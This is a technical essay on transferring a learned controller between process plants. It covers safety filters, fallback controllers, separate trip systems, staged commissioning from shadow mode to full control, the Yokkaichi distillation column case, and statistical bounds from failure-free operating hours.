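An action can be harmless for the next 15 minutes and still lead to a state from which no controller can avoid breaking a limit. A predictive safety filter addresses this by requiring an escape plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that works with any policy. When the policy proposes an action $u_L$, the filter searches for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

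$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_L-u_0\rVert$$

subject to

$$x_0=x_{\text{now}},\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb X,\quad u_i\in\mathbb U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S$$

The filter plans with a model $f$ that predicts each state $x_{i+1}$ from the one before. Every state and action in the plan must stay within the limits $\mathbb X$ and $\mathbb U$, and the plan must end in $\mathcal S$, a set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If such a plan can begin with the policy's own action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise it applies the action closest to the policy's that can begin such a plan. If it finds no plan, it follows the rest of its last plan and then switches to the controller for $\mathcal S$.

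The filter therefore needs a plant model, the current state, and a safe set with a controller that keeps the plant inside it. Suppose the tank is 2.5 °C above its set-point, the limit is 3 °C above, and the filter acts once a minute. Using plant A's gain, the filter calculates that the valve can be up to 3.9% above its normal opening for the next minute, because its plan allows for closing the valve afterwards. On plant B, that opening would take the tank to 3.7 °C above its set-point, and the correct maximum is 1.9%.

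An engineer who knows only that the gain is between 2 and 4 can require the plan to work for the whole range. The maximum is then 1.9% on both plants, which is stricter than safety requires on plant A. In general, designers allow for model error by tightening the limits inside the plan.

The guarantee no longer applies if the error is larger than the designer allowed for. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail. At 3.7 °C, for example, the tank is already outside its limit, so the planning problem has no solution. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. This is useful for a machine that can tolerate a brief violation, but it cannot save a batch that the violation has already spoiled.

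Schoellig and colleagues explain that a filter using a control barrier function needs to check only one step ahead, which takes less computation than computing a full plan. But the designer first has to find a function that marks out a safe region, and this is difficult for nonlinear plants.

The filter can also be learned. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the form of a predictive filter's optimisation but learned its parameters by reinforcement learning, without an explicit plant model. The learned filter has a formal safety certificate, and in simulation it did better than a model-based filter on safety, unnecessary intervention and computing time. However, its parameters reflect the plant they came from, so an engineer who moves the filter to plant B has to justify that move too.

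### A learned correction for a chemical reactor

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tested a safety layer on a simulated polymer reactor whose reaction can run away if it gets too hot. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Shell, trained a network to predict the cost of each action, meaning how far concentration and temperature would be from their set-points. At every step, the layer nudges the policy's action towards lower predicted cost:

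$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and moving down the slope leads towards the action with the lowest predicted cost.

Durkin and colleagues applied the layer to two policies trained on records of PI controllers with random tunings. One policy imitated the records, while the other learned which recorded actions had worked best. In the table, the worst PI run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

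| Policy | Start-up | Change to lower concentration | Change to higher concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Stronger policy | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Stronger policy, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but had little benefit for the strong one. At start-up, it slightly lowered the strong policy's average score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, a trade-off many plant owners would accept.

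An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one (average error 0.47 versus 2.20), but its corrections were less reliable. The two networks' corrections to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. Accurate cost prediction is therefore weak evidence that a correction layer works.

The term "safety layer" overstates what this layer does, because its predicted cost measures tracking error and contains no temperature limit, and it guarantees nothing about the corrected action. The network was trained on data from one reactor, so using it on another would also require new data or new tests.

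### Switching to a fallback controller

An engineer can also take control away from the policy altogether. At the chiller sites, the existing controller took over automatically if the learned one broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could switch the learned controller off manually, and someone at Trane then had to switch it back on.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from several countries wrote guidance on using AI in systems that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to add the AI system's possible failures to existing safety procedures.

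The incumbent controller is the obvious fallback on plant B, but its good record comes mostly from ordinary conditions. As a fallback, it may have to take over when the plant is in a state it would never have caused.

The threshold for switching to the fallback also has to suit the plant. Suppose a faulty policy opens the valve by 5% and holds it there. On plant A, switching when the thermometer shows 2 °C above the set-point stops the tank's temperature rise at 2.8 °C, provided that the fallback immediately returns the valve to its normal position. On plant B, the tank passes 3 °C above the set-point after 1.6 minutes, but the thermometer shows no change until 2 minutes, so no threshold on that thermometer can save the product.

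The inner layers can solve this. If a clamp holds the valve to 3% and the fallback takes over at a reading of 1 °C, the tank peaks just below 3 °C. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the 5% limit and add a rate clamp of 0.5% per minute, which lowers the peak to 2.4 °C.

Both results assume that the valve closes immediately. Control systems often make handovers smooth by starting the new controller from the valve's current position. Suppose plant B's incumbent is a PI controller with a gain of 0.625, from the same tuning rule as plant A's. If it takes over smoothly with the valve at 3%, it closes the valve over several minutes and the tank reaches about 4 °C, which spoils the product even though the incumbent is well tuned and stable. The engineer therefore has to test the fallback from the worst states that the inner layers allow, using the plant's actual handover procedure.

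### Alarms and the operator

An alarm relies on a person to act where the automatic layers haven't. In its guidance on control systems, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred.

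Those figures are of little use if there isn't time to respond. On plant B with the valve 5% open, the product spoils before the thermometer moves. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends limiting AI control that has no human in the loop. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, so if manual control is the fallback, the owner has to keep operators in practice.

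### Why the safety system is separate

The outermost layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own logic and usually its own sensors and valves. It may include trips, which shut equipment down when a measurement passes a dangerous level, and interlocks, which block hazardous actions. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves, so in most cases a person has to decide when to restart.

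Engineers keep the safety system separate from ordinary control so that one fault doesn't disable both. If the policy and the trip use the same thermometer and it reads 2 °C low, the policy overheats the tank and the trip activates 2 °C above its set point. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), the 61508 Association's guide for plant owners, gives further reasons. Separation lets engineers change the control system, which they do far more often, without disturbing the safety system, and it reduces the analysis needed to show that both are properly designed. According to the guide, newer products that run both functions in one logic unit may need significant extra measures to demonstrate independence.

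With an independent trip, owners have to prove much less about a learned policy. HSE allows them to claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for a control system that isn't designed as a safety system. If the policy achieves that rate and the trip fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, both fail together about once in 11,000 years. Without the trip, owners would have to show that the policy alone fails that rarely.

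The policy still has to be reasonably good. HSE says that failures of ordinary control must not place demands on the protective system that its designers didn't anticipate. It treats one demand a year as the boundary between low and high demand. If a poor policy triggers the trip every month, the same 1-in-1,000 failure rate gives a dangerous event about every 83 years. The engineer would also have to reassess the trip, because its designers assumed it would rarely operate.

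HSE expects operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data to support the claimed failure rate. A newly transferred policy has no operating experience on plant B. The guidance, written while parts of a major safety standard were still in draft, says engineers should treat a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and assess its risks adequately.

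Putting the policy inside the safety system would be much harder to justify. IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Its first edition (IEC, 2003), since replaced, let owners justify some programmable safety controllers by their record of earlier use. For functions at the second of four integrity levels, one condition was that the system "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration".

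The engineer also needs to check Plant B's safety system before the move. Its trip points may suit an incumbent controller that moves the valve slowly, and a faster policy could push the tank past a dangerous temperature before the trip takes effect. Either the rate clamp must keep the policy slow enough for the trip to work in time, or the engineer must redesign the trip.

### What an envelope proves about the policy

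Together, these layers can bound the harm from a bad policy, but they don't show that the policy is good. For example, limiting the valve to ±5% stops the oscillations from growing under the PI controller that made plant B unstable, but they never die out. The temperature swings by roughly 3 °C either side of the set-point about every eight minutes, and the valve spends about half its time at one limit or the other. The tank stays well within the 20 °C that the clamp guarantees, but no owner would want to run it this way. Wabersich and Zeilinger make the same distinction for their filter, which is meant to keep a system safe but may not control it well.

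A good safety layer can also make a bad policy look competent. In Durkin and colleagues' hardest task, the imitation policy scored 66.9 with correction and 4.7 without it. An owner who saw only the first number would not know how much the score depended on the correction. If the correction failed or didn't suit plant B, the owner would be left with the uncorrected policy.

An engineer can log the policy's requested action next to the applied one to count the safety layers' interventions and measure their size. The count is most informative with a perfect filter, because every intervention then corrects a real mistake by the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the plant out of the largest region where safe control remains possible.

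Practical filters are conservative, so some of their interventions are unnecessary. For a baseline, the engineer can run the existing controller's recorded actions through the same filter. If the filter would have changed 15% of those actions and changes a similar share of the learned policy's, that suggests the limits are too tight. At the chiller sites, Luo and colleagues found that the existing controller had taken actions that the learned controller's constraints ruled out, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

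Training also affects how often the filter intervenes. If the filter was active during training, the policy's reward depended on the filtered action. If the filter limited increases in valve opening to 5%, a request for 20% received the same reward as a request for 5%, so training did not favor the smaller request. Such a policy may work well with its filter and still have a high intervention rate. It also depends on that filter, so an engineer who changes the limits for plant B has to test the policy and filter together again.

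A low intervention rate is reassuring only if the filter's model matches the plant. The filter with plant A's model would not intervene when the policy commanded a 3.9% opening on plant B, so the tank would overheat and the log would show no intervention. The engineer should also count limit violations, and check the filter's prediction residuals when the intervention rate rises. If the predictions still match the plant, the policy's commands are probably worse than they were on plant A. If they don't, the filter's model needs correcting before the intervention count is much use for judging the policy.

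## Staged commissioning, from shadow mode to full control

With limits, a filter and a fallback in place, the engineer still has to decide when to let the policy move plant B's valves. Process engineers usually bring a new controller in by stages. Each stage tests something that the earlier ones couldn't, and the engineer moves on only when the controller passes an exit test agreed in advance. A sequence for plant B might look like this:

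| Stage | Question | Exit test | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | Does the controller meet its specification on simulated signals? | Every specified function works, including the response to a lost signal | Whether it fits plant B's instruments and valves |
| Site acceptance test | Are its connections to plant B correct? | Every signal has the right source, units and direction, and every off switch works | Whether it controls well |
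| Simulation on plant B's model | Should the loop be stable and stay within limits? | No failures anywhere within the model's error bounds | Effects missing from the model |
| Shadow mode | Is the advice sensible on live data? | An agreed period without unexplained advice | How the plant responds to the policy |
| Advice entered by operators | Do the accepted moves have the expected effect? | Operators accept nearly all the advice, and the plant responds as predicted | The effect of rejected moves, and of acting without a person's delay |
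| Closed loop within narrow limits, or on a few variables | Is the real loop stable near normal operation? | Swings die out after deliberate set-point changes | The response to large disturbances |
| Full authority | Does the policy respect the plant's limits and do at least as well as the incumbent? | An agreed run without a takeover, and a fair comparison with the incumbent | Rare events and later changes to the plant |

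The hotel cooling project in *From Data to Valves* uses a similar sequence of five levels of evidence. A comparison in a simulator supports claims about the simulator. Scores on recorded days held out from training describe how the policy's choices relate to the data. Shadow running tests the policy's advice. An active pilot, in which the policy moves the valves, is the first level that measures comfort and energy use. The top level certifies savings by comparing the building's actual energy use with a separate model's estimate of what it would have used under its old controller.

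### Acceptance tests and simulation

In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the control system to the owner before delivery, using simulated signals in place of the plant. The site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation. A learned policy needs a careful check of every input and output, because its network distinguishes signals only by their position. If plant B's engineers connect two thermometers in the wrong order, the policy will still produce valve positions, but it will base them on swapped readings.

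Tests of this kind found a fault in the hotel software. It displayed 78 of 104 cooling units as under active control while it was withholding every command, so an operator who trusted the label would have wrongly believed that the software was controlling those units.

Simulation on plant B's model comes next. On the heated tank, it would show the growing swings within an hour of simulated time. But the simulator has to respond correctly to the policy's actions, and the hotel project's first one often didn't. The developers built it from the building's operating log, and it predicted what would happen next from the seven most similar moments in that log. The old controller had opened the cooling valves when rooms were hot, so for some units the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most of the units serving individual zones, the valve had no effect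 in the simulator. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data.

The developers added physical rules to correct this, but eventually retired the whole simulator-trained generation for five reasons. The simulator's cause-and-effect relationships remained fragile and varied from unit to unit. Policies trained from scratch strayed into conditions that the log didn't cover, and every remedy that worked pulled them back to recorded conditions, where a simulator was unnecessary. The simulator couldn't be used to evaluate the outcomes that mattered. It took 112 seconds to start, and each new site needed its own training campaign on a graphics processor. The frozen policy couldn't adapt. The first three problems could affect any simulator built from plant B's ordinary records. The second generation learns directly from recorded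 measurements and actions, without a simulator.

### What shadow mode can reveal

In shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements and computes its actions, but none of them reaches a valve. The hotel's frozen first-generation policy has run this way on 104 units since 19 September 2026. (The developers kept it as the starting point for the second generation.)

In the first observations, the advised valve opening rose with the room temperature, as it should, with a correlation of 0.55. On the fan-coil units, which cool individual zones, the advice jumped between extremes. The policy had never trained on this type of unit, so this was a failed transfer, which the hotel discovered without making any guests uncomfortable. The live data also showed the fans switched off in 23% of fan-coil readings, whereas the training records had shown them always on. Energy savings remained unknown because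 a meter needed repair.

The system promotes a unit from shadow to active control after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 0.40, or whenever an operator orders it. It demotes the unit automatically if the measured violation rate reaches 0.60. A separate register must also list the unit as live before any command can reach its valve.

The gap between the two thresholds should stop units from switching back and forth, but the thresholds are lenient. Five hours doesn't cover a full daily cycle of weather and occupancy. In a simulated test of one unit, comfort violations fell from 57.4% under the historical control to 42.3% under the policy. If the live system counts violations the same way, it would demote a unit only after the policy had done worse than the old control. That may be tolerable in a hotel with a fallback, but a plant where one violation spoils a batch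 needs much stricter rules.

For the second generation, the developers fixed four-week criteria in advance. The new policy's advice must differ from the first generation's by a median of at most 5 percentage points, and less than 10% of it may be at the extremes. These two criteria could conflict on the fan-coil units, where the first generation's advice is itself extreme. Requiring closeness to an older controller limits surprises, but a copy of a bad controller would also meet that criterion.

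### A controller that passes in shadow and fails in the loop

During shadow running, the incumbent controller sets every valve position and so determines which temperatures the policy receives as input. Shadow running therefore doesn't test how the policy responds to the effects of its own actions.

Suppose an engineer runs plant A's PI controller in shadow on plant B. The incumbent is the PI controller with a gain of 0.625, and both have an integral time of 10 minutes. Every minute, the shadow controller starts from the valve's actual position and proposes a move. Then a cold inflow arrives that would cool the tank by 2 °C. The incumbent begins opening the valve at about 0.125% per minute. The temperature never falls more than 0.6 °C below the set-point, and the valve settles 0.5% further open.

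The shadow controller proposes about 0.5% per minute at first, and less as the tank recovers. Its proposals are always in the same direction as the incumbent's moves and never differ from them by more than about 0.4 percentage points. To an engineer reading the log, it would look like a somewhat faster version of the incumbent, which already works.

If the engineer now switches it on and the same inflow arrives, the growing swings from the first example begin. Without a clamp on the valve, the tank's temperature rises more than 3 °C above its set-point after about 35 minutes and spoils the product.

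In the shadow log, the shadow controller's moves are four times as large as the incumbent's, but the incumbent's loop stays stable only if controller gain increases by a factor of no more than 3.14. An engineer who compared these figures would reject the controller. With a neural network, the ratio between the two controllers' moves changes from moment to moment, so a high ratio is a reason to investigate, but engineers can't treat a low one as proof of stability.

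Shadow mode can also make a good controller look bad. Suppose operators run plant A by hand and leave the tank 0.5 °C below its set-point. If plant A's PI controller runs in shadow and does not account for the valve's actual position, its integral term grows by 0.125% of valve opening per minute. After an hour, this adds 7.5% to the valve opening it proposes. If the controller had been running the plant, it would have removed the error long before then. The hotel software limits this effect by keeping each proposal within 10 percentage points of the last command the valve received, regardless of which controller issued it.

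Replaying old records has the same limitation as shadow mode. The hotel developers replayed sixty days of data in two and a half days. The records show how warm each room became with the old controller's valve positions, but not how warm it would have become with the policy's. *From Data to Valves* therefore concludes that only an active pilot can show that the policy improves outcomes, but that the replay shows it is fit to take control. Even the claim about fitness seems too strong. One of the project's measures is the share of the policy's large departures from the old controller that are in the physically right direction. Plant A's controller would score perfectly on that measure on plant B before it was switched on, but not afterwards.

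### Advice entered by operators

The policy first affects the plant when operators enter its recommended moves by hand. The operators read each move and can refuse it, so good results at this stage depend on both them and the policy. For this reason, the engineer should log each refusal and the reason for it.

People also slow the loop down, which can hide instability. Suppose that every 15 minutes, an operator on plant B gets the next one-minute move from plant A's controller and enters it. When the cold inflow arrives, the controller recommends opening the valve by about 0.5%, which happens to be the right correction. By the next entry, the effect has reached the thermometer, and the controller recommends almost no further move. The tank returns smoothly to its set-point. After a few months, the operators would have good reason to trust the controller, but it would be unstable as soon as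 it could act every minute.

The engineer can avoid this by having operators enter the advice as often as the policy will eventually act, at least for a few hours. If that's too fast for a person, the next stage will be the first real test of stability.

### Closing the loop within narrow limits

Suppose the engineer gives plant A's controller direct control of plant B, but holds the valve within 0.75% of its normal opening. As with the ±5% clamp, the swings stop growing but don't die out, but now they reach only about 0.45 °C either side of the set-point. The product survives, and the operator can easily see the problem in the trend on the screen. A small deliberate change of set-point is still worthwhile because it also reveals a loop that is stable but slow to settle.

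Narrow limits also hide some faults. The policy in the earlier example, which responds four times as strongly to errors above 3 °C, could pass this stage because such small valve movements can't produce errors that large. The engineer therefore has to widen the limits in steps and repeat the set-point changes at each step. On a larger plant, the engineer may hand over a few variables at a time. Two loops that are each stable alone can be unstable together, so the engineer must repeat the tests whenever the policy takes over another variable.

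This is also the first stage at which the policy can be compared with the old controller on real outcomes. The hotel developers plan to alternate between the two from day to day. Based on how accurately their baseline model predicts energy use, they estimate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points at 68% confidence, and about four months to measure a 5% saving with the same relative accuracy.

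### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, has gone through nearly all these stages. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was a business unit of the chemical company JSR until April 2022, and Yokogawa supplied the learned controller. Almost everything published about the case comes from these companies, so outsiders can't check the results against plant data.

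Butadiene is hard to separate because the other substances in the column have similar boiling points. Waste heat from other processes supplies part of the energy, and steam supplies the rest. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Manual control was the alternative to the learned policy because earlier attempts with MPC and rule-based automation had failed (Chai, 2026, *From Automation to Autonomy*, a presentation for Yokogawa).

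The project began in August 2020. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. A joint statement by Yokogawa and JSR (Yokogawa, 2022) describes a plant model generated from design information, whereas Control Global describes a simulator built with actual plant data. The team may have used both. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that training took about 30 trials.

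Engineers then ran the policy on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. On live data, they checked product quality and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

For the next six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Before giving the policy control of the valves, the plant's technical team checked the connections to the safety and alarm systems. The policy then operated within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, operators could switch the policy off, and the team had a plan for AI malfunctions.

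The companies had defined success as at least 30 days entirely under AI control. The policy ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and stopped for planned maintenance. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that nervous operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They had already been receiving its advice for six months, so the advice stage may not have shown them everything the policy would do when it acted alone.

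Five weeks of winter couldn't show how the policy would perform in summer, and 840 hours is short compared with the time between rare failures. The test resumed after the shutdown and continued for most of a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023), in a joint statement with ENEOS Materials, reports stable liquid levels, good product and 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's steam. The statement describes no correction for differences in weather, feed or production rate between the two periods. Such differences probably don't explain all of so large a saving, but alternating days between the policy and the existing control, as at the chiller sites, would have given a better estimate.

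A manager at ENEOS Materials said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the technology had run for more than four years without model-related problems. ENEOS Materials' progress report to a Japanese government council, *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), also dates the technology's introduction to January 2022 and describes it as running continuously in February 2023.

The four years cover more than one policy, though. According to Yokogawa's interviews with the plant's staff, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and the staff were already working on another. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Yokogawa reported in a 2023 statement that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a routine shutdown. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) write in *Smart control, real impact* that the model resumed without retraining.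 Chai reports that the plant was modified in the second year with no model change or tuning, but also says the model had "learned new process dynamics". The accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

The discrepancy matters because a policy that kept working after the column was modified would be the closest this case comes to a transfer between plants. To count it as evidence of transfer, an engineer would need to know what changed in the column and whether the policy's weights changed too. Without those details, Yokkaichi shows only that a policy trained in a simulator of one column can work on that same column.

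### Later plants

Yokogawa has since used the same training algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) says it first built a simulator of that plant, trained the agents on it and checked their reliability, then introduced them in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

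Donepudi and colleagues report that, for a new customer, Yokogawa usually collects two years of process history from the site, generates a simulator from it, trains a policy on the simulator and installs the policy. ENEOS Materials seems to have followed a similar route for its second AI control project, since it mentions preparing training data in its 2024 report. Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system* reports that a different AI system, developed with Preferred Networks, has run another butadiene unit, at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, since January 2023.

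The companies in these accounts reuse the algorithm and the commissioning procedure but train a new policy for each site. None of the accounts describes copying trained weights from one plant to another. Retraining makes economic sense because an engineer needs a simulator of plant B even to test a copied policy. If training takes about 30 trials, the simulator is probably the main expense, and retraining on it may cost little more than testing the copy. Copying makes more sense when training is slow, or when the policy's record on plant A matters more than a better fit to plant B.

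### Management of change

Commissioning can also involve legal duties. In the United States, OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, enforces 29 CFR 1910.119 for processes that contain large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any such change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also train employees whose work it affects before the affected part of the process starts up.

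The employer must also carry out a pre-start-up safety review for a new facility, or for a modification significant enough to change the process safety information. This information includes safe limits for temperatures and pressures, the consequences of going outside them, and safety systems such as interlocks. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design specifications, that adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, and that operators have completed their training. In a letter to Chevron, OSHA (1996) explains that a slight modification doesn't need this review if the safety information stays the same. It must still go through management of change, unless it is a "replacement in kind".

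A replacement in kind is one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. A policy copied from plant A to plant B must satisfy plant B's specification, because it replaces plant B's controller, so having the same weights that were proven on plant A isn't enough. If that specification calls for a PI controller with particular settings, a neural network doesn't satisfy it. If it requires only that the tank stay within 1 °C of its set-point, the copy might satisfy it, but the owner would first have to show that it does so on plant B, and the exception would then save very little work. The exception fits better when a computer fails and an engineer reinstalls the same version of the policy on the same plant.

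A retrained policy is also hard to describe as a replacement in kind, so a policy that learns every night could create a new change every day. An owner could try to write one procedure that authorises updates in advance within fixed limits, but its technical basis would have to cover every policy the updates could produce.

The owner also has to carry out the pre-start-up review for a copied policy if the safety information changes. That information may stay the same if the policy works behind the same limits and trips as the incumbent and can't cause any new kind of deviation. It changes if, for example, the policy moves the valve faster and the engineer has to lower a trip point to compensate.

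## How much operating experience is enough

Once the policy has full control of plant B, each hour without a harmful event is some evidence that it works there. The simplest way to measure that evidence is to assume that harmful events happen independently and at a constant average rate.

### The zero-failure bound

An event can be anything the owner wants to be rare, such as an operator having to take over from the policy. If events happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value at which a quiet run that long would have only a 5% chance:

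$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

The 840 hours without a takeover on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi therefore support only the claim of fewer than one takeover per 280 hours, or about every 12 days. At that rate, the next 840 hours would have a 95% chance of including a takeover. The true rate may be far lower, but these hours alone can't establish that. An assessor who initially considered all rates equally plausible would now see a 50% chance of another 840 hours without a takeover.

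Showing that events occur less than once in ten years takes about 30 years of operation without one. If one event occurs in that time, the upper limit on the event rate becomes 4.7/T, where T is the years of operation, and the same claim takes 47 years to support. Even the rate that HSE accepts for an ordinary control system, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take 34 years without a failure to demonstrate.

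The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars on a larger scale. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND. Showing with 95% confidence that a car kills no more than about one person per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Strigini concludes that an assessor has to use everything that was known about the car before it started driving, and that the task may still be very hard.

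### Why some hours count for less

The formula treats an hour in January the same as an hour in August. If a policy has trouble only when cooling water is warm, even a long winter run cannot be used to bound its failure rate in summer.

Hours of operation also may not be independent trials. Suppose plant B gets a new batch of feedstock every week, and the policy either copes with a batch or doesn't. Then 840 hours contain only five trials. By the formula used earlier for simulation-gap samples, five trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 45% on the probability of failing the next one. The same formula applies to rare disturbances. If the policy has handled 12 sudden cold inflows in its first year, its chance of failing on the next could still be as high as 22%. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take 59 inflows without a failure, so it makes sense to stage some while the engineers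 are watching.

An assessor who can't tell how far the trials depend on one another can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how. Including the doubt lowers the confidence that a failure-free record can support.

Poor records weaken the evidence further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records failures but not their type, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

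A plant's takeover log has a similar weakness, because operators may take over from a policy that was about to recover or fail to notice one that needed help. After a takeover, nobody can observe what the policy would have done next. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing this for cars from data recorded before the takeover. Doing the same on plant B requires a simulator, so the count of necessary takeovers depends partly on the simulator's accuracy.

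### When plant A's record counts on plant B

An owner can add plant A's operating hours to plant B's only if the event rate is the same on both. In the heated tank example, the PI controller could run plant A for 30 years without trouble and then spoil the product on plant B about 35 minutes after the first cold inflow.

Safety standards address a similar question when an owner wants to put a familiar valve or sensor into a new safety system. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, allows equipment that is "proven in use". The equivalent in IEC 61511, the process industry's version, is "prior use". According to BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017), prior use is an alternative to showing that the device was designed to IEC 61508.

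The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding and lists the minimum evidence. The table shows how the main items apply to a learned policy.

| Evidence the owner needs | What it would mean for a policy moved to plant B |
|---|---|
| A formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe from dangerous failures | Plant A's log gives the reason for every takeover |
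| A clearly comparable application | Plant B has similar gains, delays, disturbances and lower-level loops |
| Recorded hours in use | Only hours in which the policy moved the valves count |
| Records of software revisions | Each retraining starts a new version |
| Evidence of the maker's quality and configuration management | The developers can trace the weights to particular code, data and simulator settings |

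The version requirement is a problem even for ordinary devices. exida's *What is prior use justification* points out that by the time an owner has enough data on a device, the maker may have replaced it with a newer version. Process Online's *Proven in prior use* gives 100,000 unit hours as the guide figure for one version of a safety element. Ten plants running the same frozen policy would collect that in about 14 months, but a policy that retrains every night runs each version for no more than 24 hours.

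"Proven" also overstates the evidence. With no failures, 100,000 hours of operation support an upper limit of about one failure per 33,000 hours, or one in just under four years of continuous running.

These rules cover equipment in safety systems. A policy backed by an independent trip doesn't have to meet them, but checking plant A's record against the list is still a good way to find out what the record is missing.

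### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4, where it had a good flight record.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The number always stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster, so the conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. On Ariane 5, the calculation that used this number served no purpose after lift-off.

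The navigation software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4 would have met the requirement for an unchanged version, but its new application wasn't comparable. A ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. For a learned policy, the equivalent check is to compare the measurements expected on plant B with the range the policy received on plant A. A second copy of the policy would not be a useful backup because it would fail on the same inputs, as the second navigation unit did.

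### Giving plant A's record partial credit

If the plants are similar, discarding plant A's record wastes good evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes current practice with self-driving cars as often counting an old record in full or not at all, and offers a way to count it in part.

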